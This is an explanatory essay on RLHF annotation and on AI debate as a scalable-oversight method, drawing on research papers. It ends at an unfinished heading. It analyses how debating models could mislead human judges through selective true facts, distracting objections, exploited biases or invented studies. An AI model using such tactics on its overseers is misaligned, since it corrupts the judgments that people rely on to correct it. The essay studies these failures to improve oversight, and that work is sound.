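# Using debate between AI models to bring out what individual annotators leave unsaid

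## What an annotator's answer leaves out

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of human writing. This makes the model fluent but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Developers then adjust it using the judgments of annotators, people who are paid or asked to rate, compare or label what a model has written. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from the annotators' choices.

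The method drew wide attention with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors as annotators, who preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The researchers also noted that the training had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and themselves. Some developers now use AI feedback, which replaces the annotators' judgments with another model's. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human and AI feedback.

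An annotator's judgment usually reaches the developers as a single choice between two answers, and much of what is relevant to that choice goes unrecorded. One proposal for recovering more of it is to have two AI models debate the answer before the annotator decides. How much debate could recover depends on what is missing, and the best way to find that out is to look at an ordinary annotation task.

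### From a click to a training signal

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an annotation task at Anthropic. An annotator types a message to a model, sees two answers, and picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continues, and the annotator typically makes about four choices before it ends.

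*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reprints a conversation from the Anthropic data in which a user asks how much shrimp a person with a shellfish allergy can eat. The model answers with a strange exposure scale, which it credits to a professional academy of allergists. On that scale, about six shrimp might make a highly allergic person slightly sick. The user concludes that three must be fine. One candidate reply advises against three shrimp for a first exposure but calls a serious consequence very unlikely. Suppose the other reply, invented here for illustration, tells the user to eat none and see a doctor. The annotator reads both, picks the more cautious one, and moves on.

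Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks down what follows into four steps:

1. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. Where several annotators ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any output.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot until its outputs score higher.

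Step 2 is often skipped because, by convention, a single annotator judges each pair, as *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out.

The third step has a simple formula at its core. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. For every pair, training tries to make this penalty small:

penalty = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

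The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the reward model's estimated probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen answer. If the cautious shrimp reply scores one point above its rival, the estimate is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the estimate falls to 0.27, the penalty rises to 1.31, and training shifts the scores towards the annotator's choice.

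The formula includes the prompt, the two answers and their order, but not why the annotator preferred one. As Lambert observes, the chosen answer only beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The strength of the preference also tends to be lost. Bai and colleagues let annotators express it, used it to discard the faintest preferences, and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. An annotator who thought the reassuring shrimp reply could kill someone would have sent the same signal as one who found it rather badly written.

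### Three kinds of omission

An unstated consideration is anything relevant to a judgment that the recorded answer does not convey. The three kinds are facts the annotator doesn't know, points the annotator overlooked, and reasons the annotator wasn't asked to give. They differ in where the missing material is.

**Unknown facts** are those the annotator does not have. The shrimp annotator may not know how small an amount can set off a dangerous reaction, or may mistake the exposure scale for real medicine. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. *Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in people's votes between chatbots that search the web. Voters favored answers with citations that supported the claim beside them (a coefficient of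 0.29), and favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Some annotators are more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that annotators on a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred answers with fewer citations and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Annotators can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. That may explain part of the difference, though who is voting probably matters too.

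Errors of this kind may also carry over into the reward model. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how American presidential elections work, comparing an answer that admitted ignorance and suggested a search with a fluent, detailed one that gave the total number of electors as 270. The total is actually 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. Researchers had written both answers by hand, so they were unlike the text the reward model was trained on, which may partly explain the failure.

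**Overlooked points** are considerations the annotator would accept at once but did not think of. Anyone comparing the shrimp replies would agree that it matters whether the user is asking for a child, or that a good reply should retract the bogus scale from earlier in the conversation, but it is much harder to think of these points unprompted.

Disagreement between annotators can be a sign that some of them left something out. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected three to five judgments on each of some 40,000 pairs of responses. They dropped pairs on which even the three closest judgments were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had "missed important aspects of consideration". An earlier NVIDIA paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), reports how much such filtering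 raises agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the raw judgments scored 0.49. Keeping only the three closest judgments per pair and discarding the pairs that were still widely split raised the score to 0.84.

The filter makes the data more consistent, but it doesn't correct what annotators missed. When one annotator notices something the others don't, it removes the pair without recording what that annotator noticed. A pair on which every annotator misses the same point still goes into training, because they all agree.

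**Unasked reasons** are things the annotator knows or has lived through that the task gives no way to express. An annotator who has been hospitalised by a shellfish allergy has grounds that would interest any developer for rejecting the reassuring reply, but the interface records only a click. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for whatever affects an annotator's answer but never reaches the reward model. The term covers noise and differing instructions as well as personal circumstances.

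The leading example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but doesn't record their incomes. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and the students who depend on it lose out.

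Suppose 80% of customers are well off and gain 1 unit from seeing other content, while the remaining 20% gain 10 units from seeing the grant. On average, showing the grant is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, a reward model trained by the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives and doesn't account for how much each person has at stake.

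The obvious fix is to ask annotators for their reasons, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected a written justification with each choice. They then trained one model to write the justification before naming the better answer, and a matching model to name only the better answer. On a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons, the model trained on justifications scored 88.1 and the other scored 90.0. The gap is small and reflects only one way of using the justifications, so a better method might reverse it. Still, collecting annotators' reasons does not by itself get them into the trained model.

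All three kinds assume that the annotator has a view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is true for a good share of RLHF data.

### Why direct questions go wrong

The proposal to use debate for this purpose owes much to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell started with the simplest way to teach a machine what people value, asking them many direct questions, and gave four reasons why the answers will be unreliable.

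- **Bias.** Direct questions tend to elicit fast, heuristic judgment, which carries cognitive biases and ethical ones, such as favouring one's own group.
- **Missing knowledge.** Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.
- **Limited capacity.** Designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than a person can do, certainly in the time an annotator has.
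- **Correctness that depends on a community.** In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the correct return may be at least half, and in another something else. Asking former players what a trustee *should* return could reveal the local norm, where asking them what most trustees *do* return would not.

Irving and Askell held that a right answer still exists in such cases. Roughly, it is the answer the person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They suspected that people would answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less accurately than the same question "in light of argument S", and they called for experiments to test this.

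Their list explains why an answer might be wrong. It matches two of the categories fairly well: missing knowledge, and sometimes ignorance of a community's norms, fall under unknown facts, and bias and limited capacity fall under overlooked points. It doesn't cover unasked reasons, because an annotator can choose correctly, for excellent reasons, and those reasons will still be lost.

Disagreement between annotators often reflects a difference in taste, so it doesn't reliably show where an answer has left something out. Padmakumar and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the best season of the year, where "fall" and "summer" are equally good answers. On prompts like this, a standard reward model's predictions correlated with estimated public preference at 0.57, compared with 0.80 on prompts with one right answer.

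Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to find out where disagreement in RLHF data comes from. They had 33 graduate students in computer science label 720 items from the Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one, students rated each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between two answers and recorded how much better the chosen one was. Each item had the same two annotators in both formats. If the items themselves caused the disagreement, the students should have disagreed on the same items both times.

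The items that sharply divided the students in one format were mostly not the ones that did so in the other. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was 0.2, even though overall agreement was moderate and about equal in the two formats. Individual students were not very consistent either. The preference implied by a student's separate ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators.

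The conclusion about format seems sound, but with two annotators per item, careless or random answers would also produce disagreements that don't recur. The conclusion about annotators rests on comparing the students with language models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and this comparison provides little evidence of how groups of people differ. The study does show that a recorded preference depends partly on how someone asked for it. Showing annotators arguments also changes the format, so we should expect it to change their answers, though not necessarily to improve them.

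### Debate and its alternatives

In a **debate**, two AI models argue before a judge about which answer to a question is right, and each is rewarded for winning. Irving and Askell give the example of a person deciding where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The model arguing for Alaska objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The hope is that each model has a motive to mention what the other leaves out.

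The **judge** is the person or weaker model that reads the arguments and decides who wins. An annotator who sees a debate before choosing is a judge. Because the judge decides the winner, the debaters learn to make whatever arguments persuade that judge, whether or not the arguments are sound.

**Consultancy** is the usual comparison for debate. A single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and no opponent replies. If judges do as well with the single model as with two debaters, the opponent hasn't helped them.

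A **critique** is a model's single statement of what is wrong with an answer. No reply follows, so the annotator sees the objection but no defence of the answer. A model critiquing the reassuring shrimp reply might point out that the exposure scale earlier in the conversation has no medical basis.

How useful debate could be depends on what the annotator's answer leaves out. An annotator who lacks a fact needs someone to supply it and a way to tell whether it is true. If the annotator has overlooked a point, a reminder may be enough, since they can then weigh it unaided. If nobody asked for the annotator's reasons, the direct remedy is to ask, because the annotator already knows them. Two models that know nothing about the annotator can guess at those reasons or prompt the annotator to volunteer them, but they cannot supply them. An experiment in which the debaters can read a text that the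 judge cannot see is therefore evidence about whether debate helps when facts are missing, but hardly any evidence about whether it brings out reasons nobody asked for.

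## The case that opposed debaters say what one annotator would not

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models for tasks that people cannot judge unaided by having the models argue against each other before a human judge. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, but the answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. Another model could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed in a way the judge can't see. The model that gave the answer therefore needs a chance to reply, and the critic needs a chance to respond. The debate can continue until the judge has enough information to decide.

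### The rules and the holiday example

The simplest version of the game works as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts each of them to win as often as possible.

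After training, a developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answers, because training has favoured answers that stand up to attack.

Irving and colleagues' holiday debate over Alaska and Bali shows why each debater speaks up. Alice opens with Alaska. The judge, who is also the traveller, can't tell whether somewhere better exists, and Alice has no reason to mention it if it does. Bob does, because he loses unless he can beat Alaska. He suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards it. In an ordinary annotation task, the judge would then click on Bali and the record would end.

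Alice is now losing, so she raises a problem with Bali, the late passport. The traveller had forgotten about it, which makes it an overlooked point, and Bob had no motive to mention it because it undermines his answer. The judge now favours Alaska, so Bob responds that the traveller can use the expedited service. The traveller hadn't heard of this service, which makes it an unknown fact, and Alice had a strong motive not to mention it. If she has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

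The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, then sure of Alaska after hearing about the passport. So the debate continues until one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind, even if the judge felt ready to decide earlier. Neither debater has to be fair-minded, because the opponent supplies whatever a debater leaves out to protect its own answer. But the opponent can supply only what it knows, and Alice's objection works because she knows about this traveller's passport.

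### One line of argument for the whole tree

The exchange about the passport leaves out most of the considerations relevant to the choice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows a larger tree of possible arguments about the same holiday, with branches on jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour. For a hard question, no judge could read the whole tree, so the 2018 proposal treats a single path through it as evidence about the rest, as long as strong debaters chose that path.

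If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, because she was trained to pick the line most likely to win. Since she chose the passport and still lost, her other objections would probably have failed too. Irving and Askell sketch one of them. Alice says Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Similarly, an amateur watching professionals play Go can't evaluate the individual moves but can count the score at the end, which gives some evidence about which moves were good.

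The shortcut needs some unusual rules. A debater who abandons an answer loses. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. Without this rule, a debater could win by making more claims than anyone has time to answer. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find the rule unnatural and still believe a convincing point that nobody attacked.

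A perfect debate contains only the points that decide the verdict, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to recover unstated considerations. Bali's nicer beaches never come up, so the judge may choose correctly while most of the relevant reasons stay unsaid. Some choices also depend on the combined weight of many small considerations. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize the overall evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. That works if the considerations simply add up, but the researchers were not sure that it works in general.

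The whole case rests on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, each debater's winning strategy is to tell the truth convincingly and look for details the other missed. For it to hold with the actual judge, a refutation must exist, the opponent must find it and fit it into the time allowed, and the judge must recognise it as a refutation.

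Suppose Alice falsely says that Bali's airport has closed. Bob can refute her if the judge can check a notice from the airport. If the judge can't check anything, the judge has only Alice's word against Bob's. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin that the judge never sees, since no amount of debate will usefully settle whether it landed heads. They considered the central claim a question for experiments, and the only formal experiment they ran used images of handwritten digits.

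### What a weak judge could decide in principle

Irving and colleagues support their optimism with an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. In place of the human judge they put H, a fast algorithm that outputs yes or no. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The more often they speak, the harder the problems that H can decide:

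- With no debaters, H works out the answer to a problem q alone. The problems it can solve this way form the class P.
- With one model, H only has to check a proposed solution x. The answer to q is yes if some x makes H(q, x) = 1. This is the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. RLHF belongs at this level, because an annotator has to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to produce one.
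- With two debaters who make one statement each, the answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Alice needs a claim x that survives every objection y that Bob could raise.
- With more turns, the pattern continues: there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of q, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

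PSPACE contains both P and NP, and computer scientists believe it is far larger. Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can decide such hard problems. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes are below 16 and says seven. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15.

The figure for the lower half is correct, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice divides the three primes she claimed there into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, and Alice says that one prime is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes that either 14 or 15 is prime, so Alice has to name the prime. She says 15, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

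The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2³⁰ (just over a billion) takes only 30 rounds. If Alice's total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. He has no error to follow if her total is true and she splits it truthfully.

Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and do not expect practical training methods to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy suggests that debaters can be useful beyond the judge's own limits, provided that human judges are as reliable on small questions as H is. However, an honest Alice has to know the right total to defend it, and finding it for a large range can take an exponential amount of computation.

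### How many human judgments a debate needs

Real models have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater might win because its honest opponent can't keep up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They call these debates doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both have manageable workloads.

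Brown-Cohen and colleagues also changed how human judgment enters the mathematics by treating it as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it reached the answer. Complexity theorists had earlier proved theorems about how a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful prover, but the main ones fail when the work involves consulting an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that checking becomes possible again if two provers compete, which is a good theoretical reason to want an opponent. It may not be decisive, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for the same kind of work.

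Work on doubly-efficient debate uses the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but no developer can pay experts to read every draft in full. In this kind of debate, one model sets out its reasoning step by step, its opponent points to a step it disputes, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

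This works only if the models can write out their reasoning in a form that people could confirm, given enough time and care. An opponent must also be able to find the errors, which may not be possible when arguments are obfuscated. Debate can also miss unstated considerations, because the debaters have to predict how people would judge each step, and people weigh in only where the debaters disagree. If both models mispredict a judgment in the same way, neither has a reason to dispute that step, and the mistake goes uncorrected.

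In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step, and the two earlier values it depends on.

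For a calculation of m elementary steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(m) + 3 bits.

The judge therefore reads about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps, and about 43 for one with a trillion. More generally, the 2026 analysis proves that if a polynomial-length debate can decide a question, a judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

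About 20 queries is the minimum for a million-bit input when every bit matters, although the paper gives that figure for any problem, however complex. The upper bound also depends on the work needed to check the debate, though it rises very slowly. A query means reading one bit, which is a poor measure of an annotator's time, because following a single disputed step in a medical argument could take an hour. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds for weaker debaters, and whether anything similar happens in debates between actual language models.

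They also leave open how questions about human values would affect the count. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) works on that question, again by treating human judgment as an oracle and looking for debates that consult it as rarely as possible. But an oracle's answers define what counts as correct, so we cannot use this theory to predict what happens when the judge gets the small questions wrong.

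### Good judges and bad judges

Irving and Askell suggest asking whether people prefer A or B "in light of argument S", but this leaves open who chooses S. A person who wants A to win will choose an argument that favours A. In a debate, the opponent can answer S before the judge decides. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that debate can help judges do better than they could alone, because people can often follow an argument they would never have thought of. If a judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, an honest debater can tell them.

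One of Irving and Askell's proposed experiments builds on a study of hiring bias. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and otherwise identical résumés drew different response rates. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate to the decision. A debater who argued against a candidate because of the name might look obviously racist, which might change at least some judges' minds. Irving and Askell noted that the comparison would be imperfect because the original employers didn't know they were in an experiment.

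The same process can make a judge's answers worse. If a judge likes having a prejudice confirmed, the debaters who confirm it win, and training makes them better at confirming it. Irving and Askell conjectured that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but magnifies the errors of judges below it.

Majority voting, which they discuss as a way to combine judges, has a similar threshold. If 11 judges vote independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

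Irving and Askell say that the threshold for debate is an intuition, not a theorem. It might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them, and there could be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly helps nor clearly hurts. They did not know whether people are above or below the threshold. Irving and colleagues had already raised the concern that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

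Irving and Askell found another problem when they tried a few informal debates between human experts on theoretical computer science. A layperson judging one debate picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert could easily have cleared this up but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In a later debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that the judge can also have something relevant to say and no chance to say it, and that a debate between two other people won't necessarily bring it out.

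### Opposed advocates in economics

Economists studied competition between biased informants long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information. In its model, interested parties can hide what they know but cannot lie about it.

"Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is shrewd and well informed. Suppose a used-car seller doesn't mention a car's mileage. A buyer who knows that mileage matters, and that sellers like to advertise a low figure, will assume the worst, so any seller with a decent figure does better to disclose it. This reasoning fails if the buyer has never thought about mileage, and an annotator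 who has overlooked a point is like that buyer.

Competition isn't generally enough for an uninformed decision maker either, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The decision maker may then need little or no prior knowledge or shrewdness. In *Competition in Persuasion*, the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that at least one informant wants the truth known, whatever it turns out to be.

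A debate between two answers meets this condition for any fact that favours one answer over the other, but not for a fact that counts equally against both. Suppose both replies to the user with the shellfish allergy leave the bogus exposure scale uncorrected. Neither debater gains by mentioning this, so both have reason to spend their turns on something else. In the game Irving and colleagues described, a debater could have opened with a better reply that retracted the scale. Annotation tasks usually fix the two answers in advance, which removes that option.

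Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to look for it. In their model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe it in *Sequential Advocacy*, a decision maker must choose between policy A, policy B and the status quo. Evidence may exist for either policy, but looking for it takes effort, and if evidence for both turns up, the findings cancel out and the status quo stays. The decision maker cannot verify effort or evidence well enough to write them into a contract, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

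A hypothetical example shows why one neutral investigator is a bad choice here. If each search succeeds half the time, an investigator who earns a fee whenever the policy changes, and who looks only for evidence in favour of A, will earn it half the time. Looking for evidence on both sides doubles the work, but the chance of finding exactly one piece of evidence is still one half, because the extra search is as likely to cancel an earlier finding as to produce a useful one. Paying for the status quo instead would reward an investigator who did no work.

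The decision maker could instead hire an advocate for each policy and pay each only if their own policy wins. An advocate who searches will win a quarter of the time, when they find evidence and their opponent doesn't. A fee of four times the cost of searching is just enough to make searching worthwhile, so both advocates search and the decision maker hears both sides. A debater that wins or loses on the judge's verdict is in much the same position as these advocates. A single model that must present both sides, and whose reward also depends on the verdict, is closer to the neutral investigator.

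Having the advocates search in turn can help further. Beniers and colleagues found that if both search at once, one may stop when it learns that the other has found something, because the best outcome still possible is the status quo, which earns it no reward. If they search in turn, the decision maker can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first one found. But this makes either the decision slower or the search less thorough.

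*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) also supports taking turns. It studies organisations where people can fabricate data, though doing so uses up resources. It finds that publicly consulting people with opposed interests, one after another, is the only arrangement that is efficient, resistant to collusion and as simple as possible.

The comparison with AI debate is weakest on how easily debaters can fabricate evidence. Milgrom and Roberts ruled out falsified information, and the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model can neither forge nor conceal evidence, so an advocate who finds nothing has nothing to present. A language model can invent a medical study about as easily as it can cite a real one. Unless the judge can look the study up, the only deterrent is the chance that the opponent will expose the invention and the judge will believe the opponent.

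## The objection that debaters say what wins

A debater can mislead a judge without lying, by making only the true statements that help its case. The central claim of "AI safety via debate" is about lies, not this kind of omission. The opponent will fill a gap only if it has a turn to spare and no better use for it. So a debater mentions a fact when it favours its own side and would move this judge more than anything else it could say in that turn. Many relevant facts go unmentioned because they are too minor to be worth a turn or take too long to explain.

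### Debates in which nobody lies

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the problem with a model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a quantity that depends on some of those facts, such as the probability that a claim is true. The game then runs as follows:

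1. Both debaters see every fact, and each states an answer between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed N facts.
3. The judge forms a belief b from the revealed facts and some prior expectations.
4. A debater who answered a₁ against an opponent's a₂ scores |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the opponent scores minus that amount.

The debaters don't lie in this game, because the judge can check one fact per debate and the opponent would point to the false one. The judge handles probabilities perfectly, except that it treats the revealed facts as if they had turned up by chance, when a debater picked them.

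The scoring rule rewards the debater whose answer was closer to the judge's final belief, so the truth affects the score only through that belief. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best opening answers are those that predict the judge's final belief. This matters for the plan to train models by debate and then use only their opening answers, because if the debate would leave the judge mistaken, a model trained this way would learn to open with the same mistake.

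If the correct answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate gets it right, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more fact, the debate is no longer guaranteed to get it right. For some questions the debate's answer is then off by half the scale on average, and in the worst case it is as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

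A question is **unfair** when one side needs many more facts than the other. Suppose the question is whether a dish is safe for someone with a shellfish allergy. All five ingredients must be free of shellfish, and the judge gives each an even chance of being so, which puts the sprobability that the dish is safe at 1/32, or about 3%. All five are in fact free of shellfish, but the honest debater has only three turns and can clear only three ingredients, which raises the probability to 25%. The opponent spends its turns on true but irrelevant facts about the price of the dish and the colour of the plate.

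An **unstable** question stays open until the last fact is in. The purest case is a question whose answer is "yes" if an odd number of facts hold. If each fact has an even chance of holding, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters reveal the last one. If each fact rarely holds, the judge is confident throughout but changes sides each time one does. With three facts left, each with a 5% chance of holding, the judge is 86% sure of the answer. If the next fact holds, the judge becomes just over 90% sure of the opposite. The holiday debate was a little like this, since stopping it one turn earlier would have sent the traveller to Alaska instead of Bali.

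Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this kind of failure by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the result can also stay the same and be wrong. In the dish example, the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

The third kind involves **distracting evidence**, an objection that looks fatal but has a complete answer. Kovařík and Carey model it as an unlikely problem paired with an equally unlikely fix. When a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the honest debater's answer drops sharply, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Both debaters are then back where they started, with one turn fewer. If the fix takes several facts to establish, a single objection can use up several of the honest debater's turns.

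Alice's point about the passport fits this description, since Bob's reply about the expedited service fully refuted it. Someone who wants a record of everything relevant to the holiday might be glad to have both points. But if Bob had only one turn after his opening, he would have used it on passports. The rule that a debater loses once the opponent refutes a single point would discourage Alice from using up his turn this way, if the judge applies it.

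### When the weaker case has the best single argument

Short debates can also go wrong on questions that resemble a list of pros and cons, where each consideration has a certain weight and the weights add up. Kovařík and Carey analyse this case too. Many everyday questions are closer to it than to the three hard cases, which may seem contrived.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. A probability p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% is 0, 73% is +1 and 27% is −1. If the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, each one shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. A piece worth +2 is about seven times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, and a piece worth −3 is about twenty times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

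Suppose the judge starts at 0. The evidence for a claim is worth +2, +1, +1 and +1, and the evidence against it is worth −3 and −0.5. Someone who heard all six pieces would reach 5 − 3.5 = +1.5, or 82%. In a debate, each side does best to use its strongest arguments:

| Arguments per side | Total for | Total against | Judge's log-odds | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
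| 2 | +3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 3 | +4 | −3.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | +5 | −3.5 | +1.5 | 82% |

The side arguing against the claim has only two arguments and fills its remaining turns with irrelevant facts. The other side's case keeps getting stronger, but it needs a third turn to convince the judge. Short debates favour a side with a few strong points over one with many weak ones. This bias is worrying for annotation, where one answer is often better in several small ways and worse in one conspicuous way.

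A lone advocate with two arguments would leave the judge at +3 (95%) when arguing for the claim, or −3.5 (3%) when arguing against it. The two-argument debate ends at 38%, so the opponent keeps the judge from either extreme. But a judge who has to choose will reject the claim in every such debate, although the full evidence supports it. If a coin toss decided which side a lone advocate argued, the same judge would be right half the time. A more careful judge would discount a lone advocate's case because nobody had presented the other side.

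The judge can sometimes tell that a debate was too short. If both sides lead with their strongest arguments, no argument a side has left unsaid can be stronger than its last one. After two arguments each, the last ones were worth 1 and 0.5. If the judge knows that six facts matter in total, the two unheard ones can shift the result by at most 2, so the result on the full evidence must lie between −2.5 and +1.5. The correct figure is at the edge of that range. But this calculation depends on knowing how many facts matter, and annotators who have overlooked some usually don't know how many.

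Debate does better when importance falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey consider questions where the second fact can matter at most half as much as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on. They let each argument reveal one binary digit of a fact, and prove that with N arguments per side the error is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where L is roughly the most that the answer could vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. Nine arguments per side bring the error down to an eighth of L, and twenty-five bring it down to a thirty-second.

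Unlike the debaters in this model, real debaters can also make a claim about many facts at once. "None of the five ingredients contains shellfish" takes one turn, and the opponent must then name an ingredient that does or give up. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to the success of debate. They describe two debaters arguing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, before a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, the other says it is a collar on a white cat, and they narrow the dispute until it depends on the colour of a single pixel. Such claims make unfair questions much fairer, but when a sweeping claim is false, the honest debater has to find the error.

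### Obfuscated arguments

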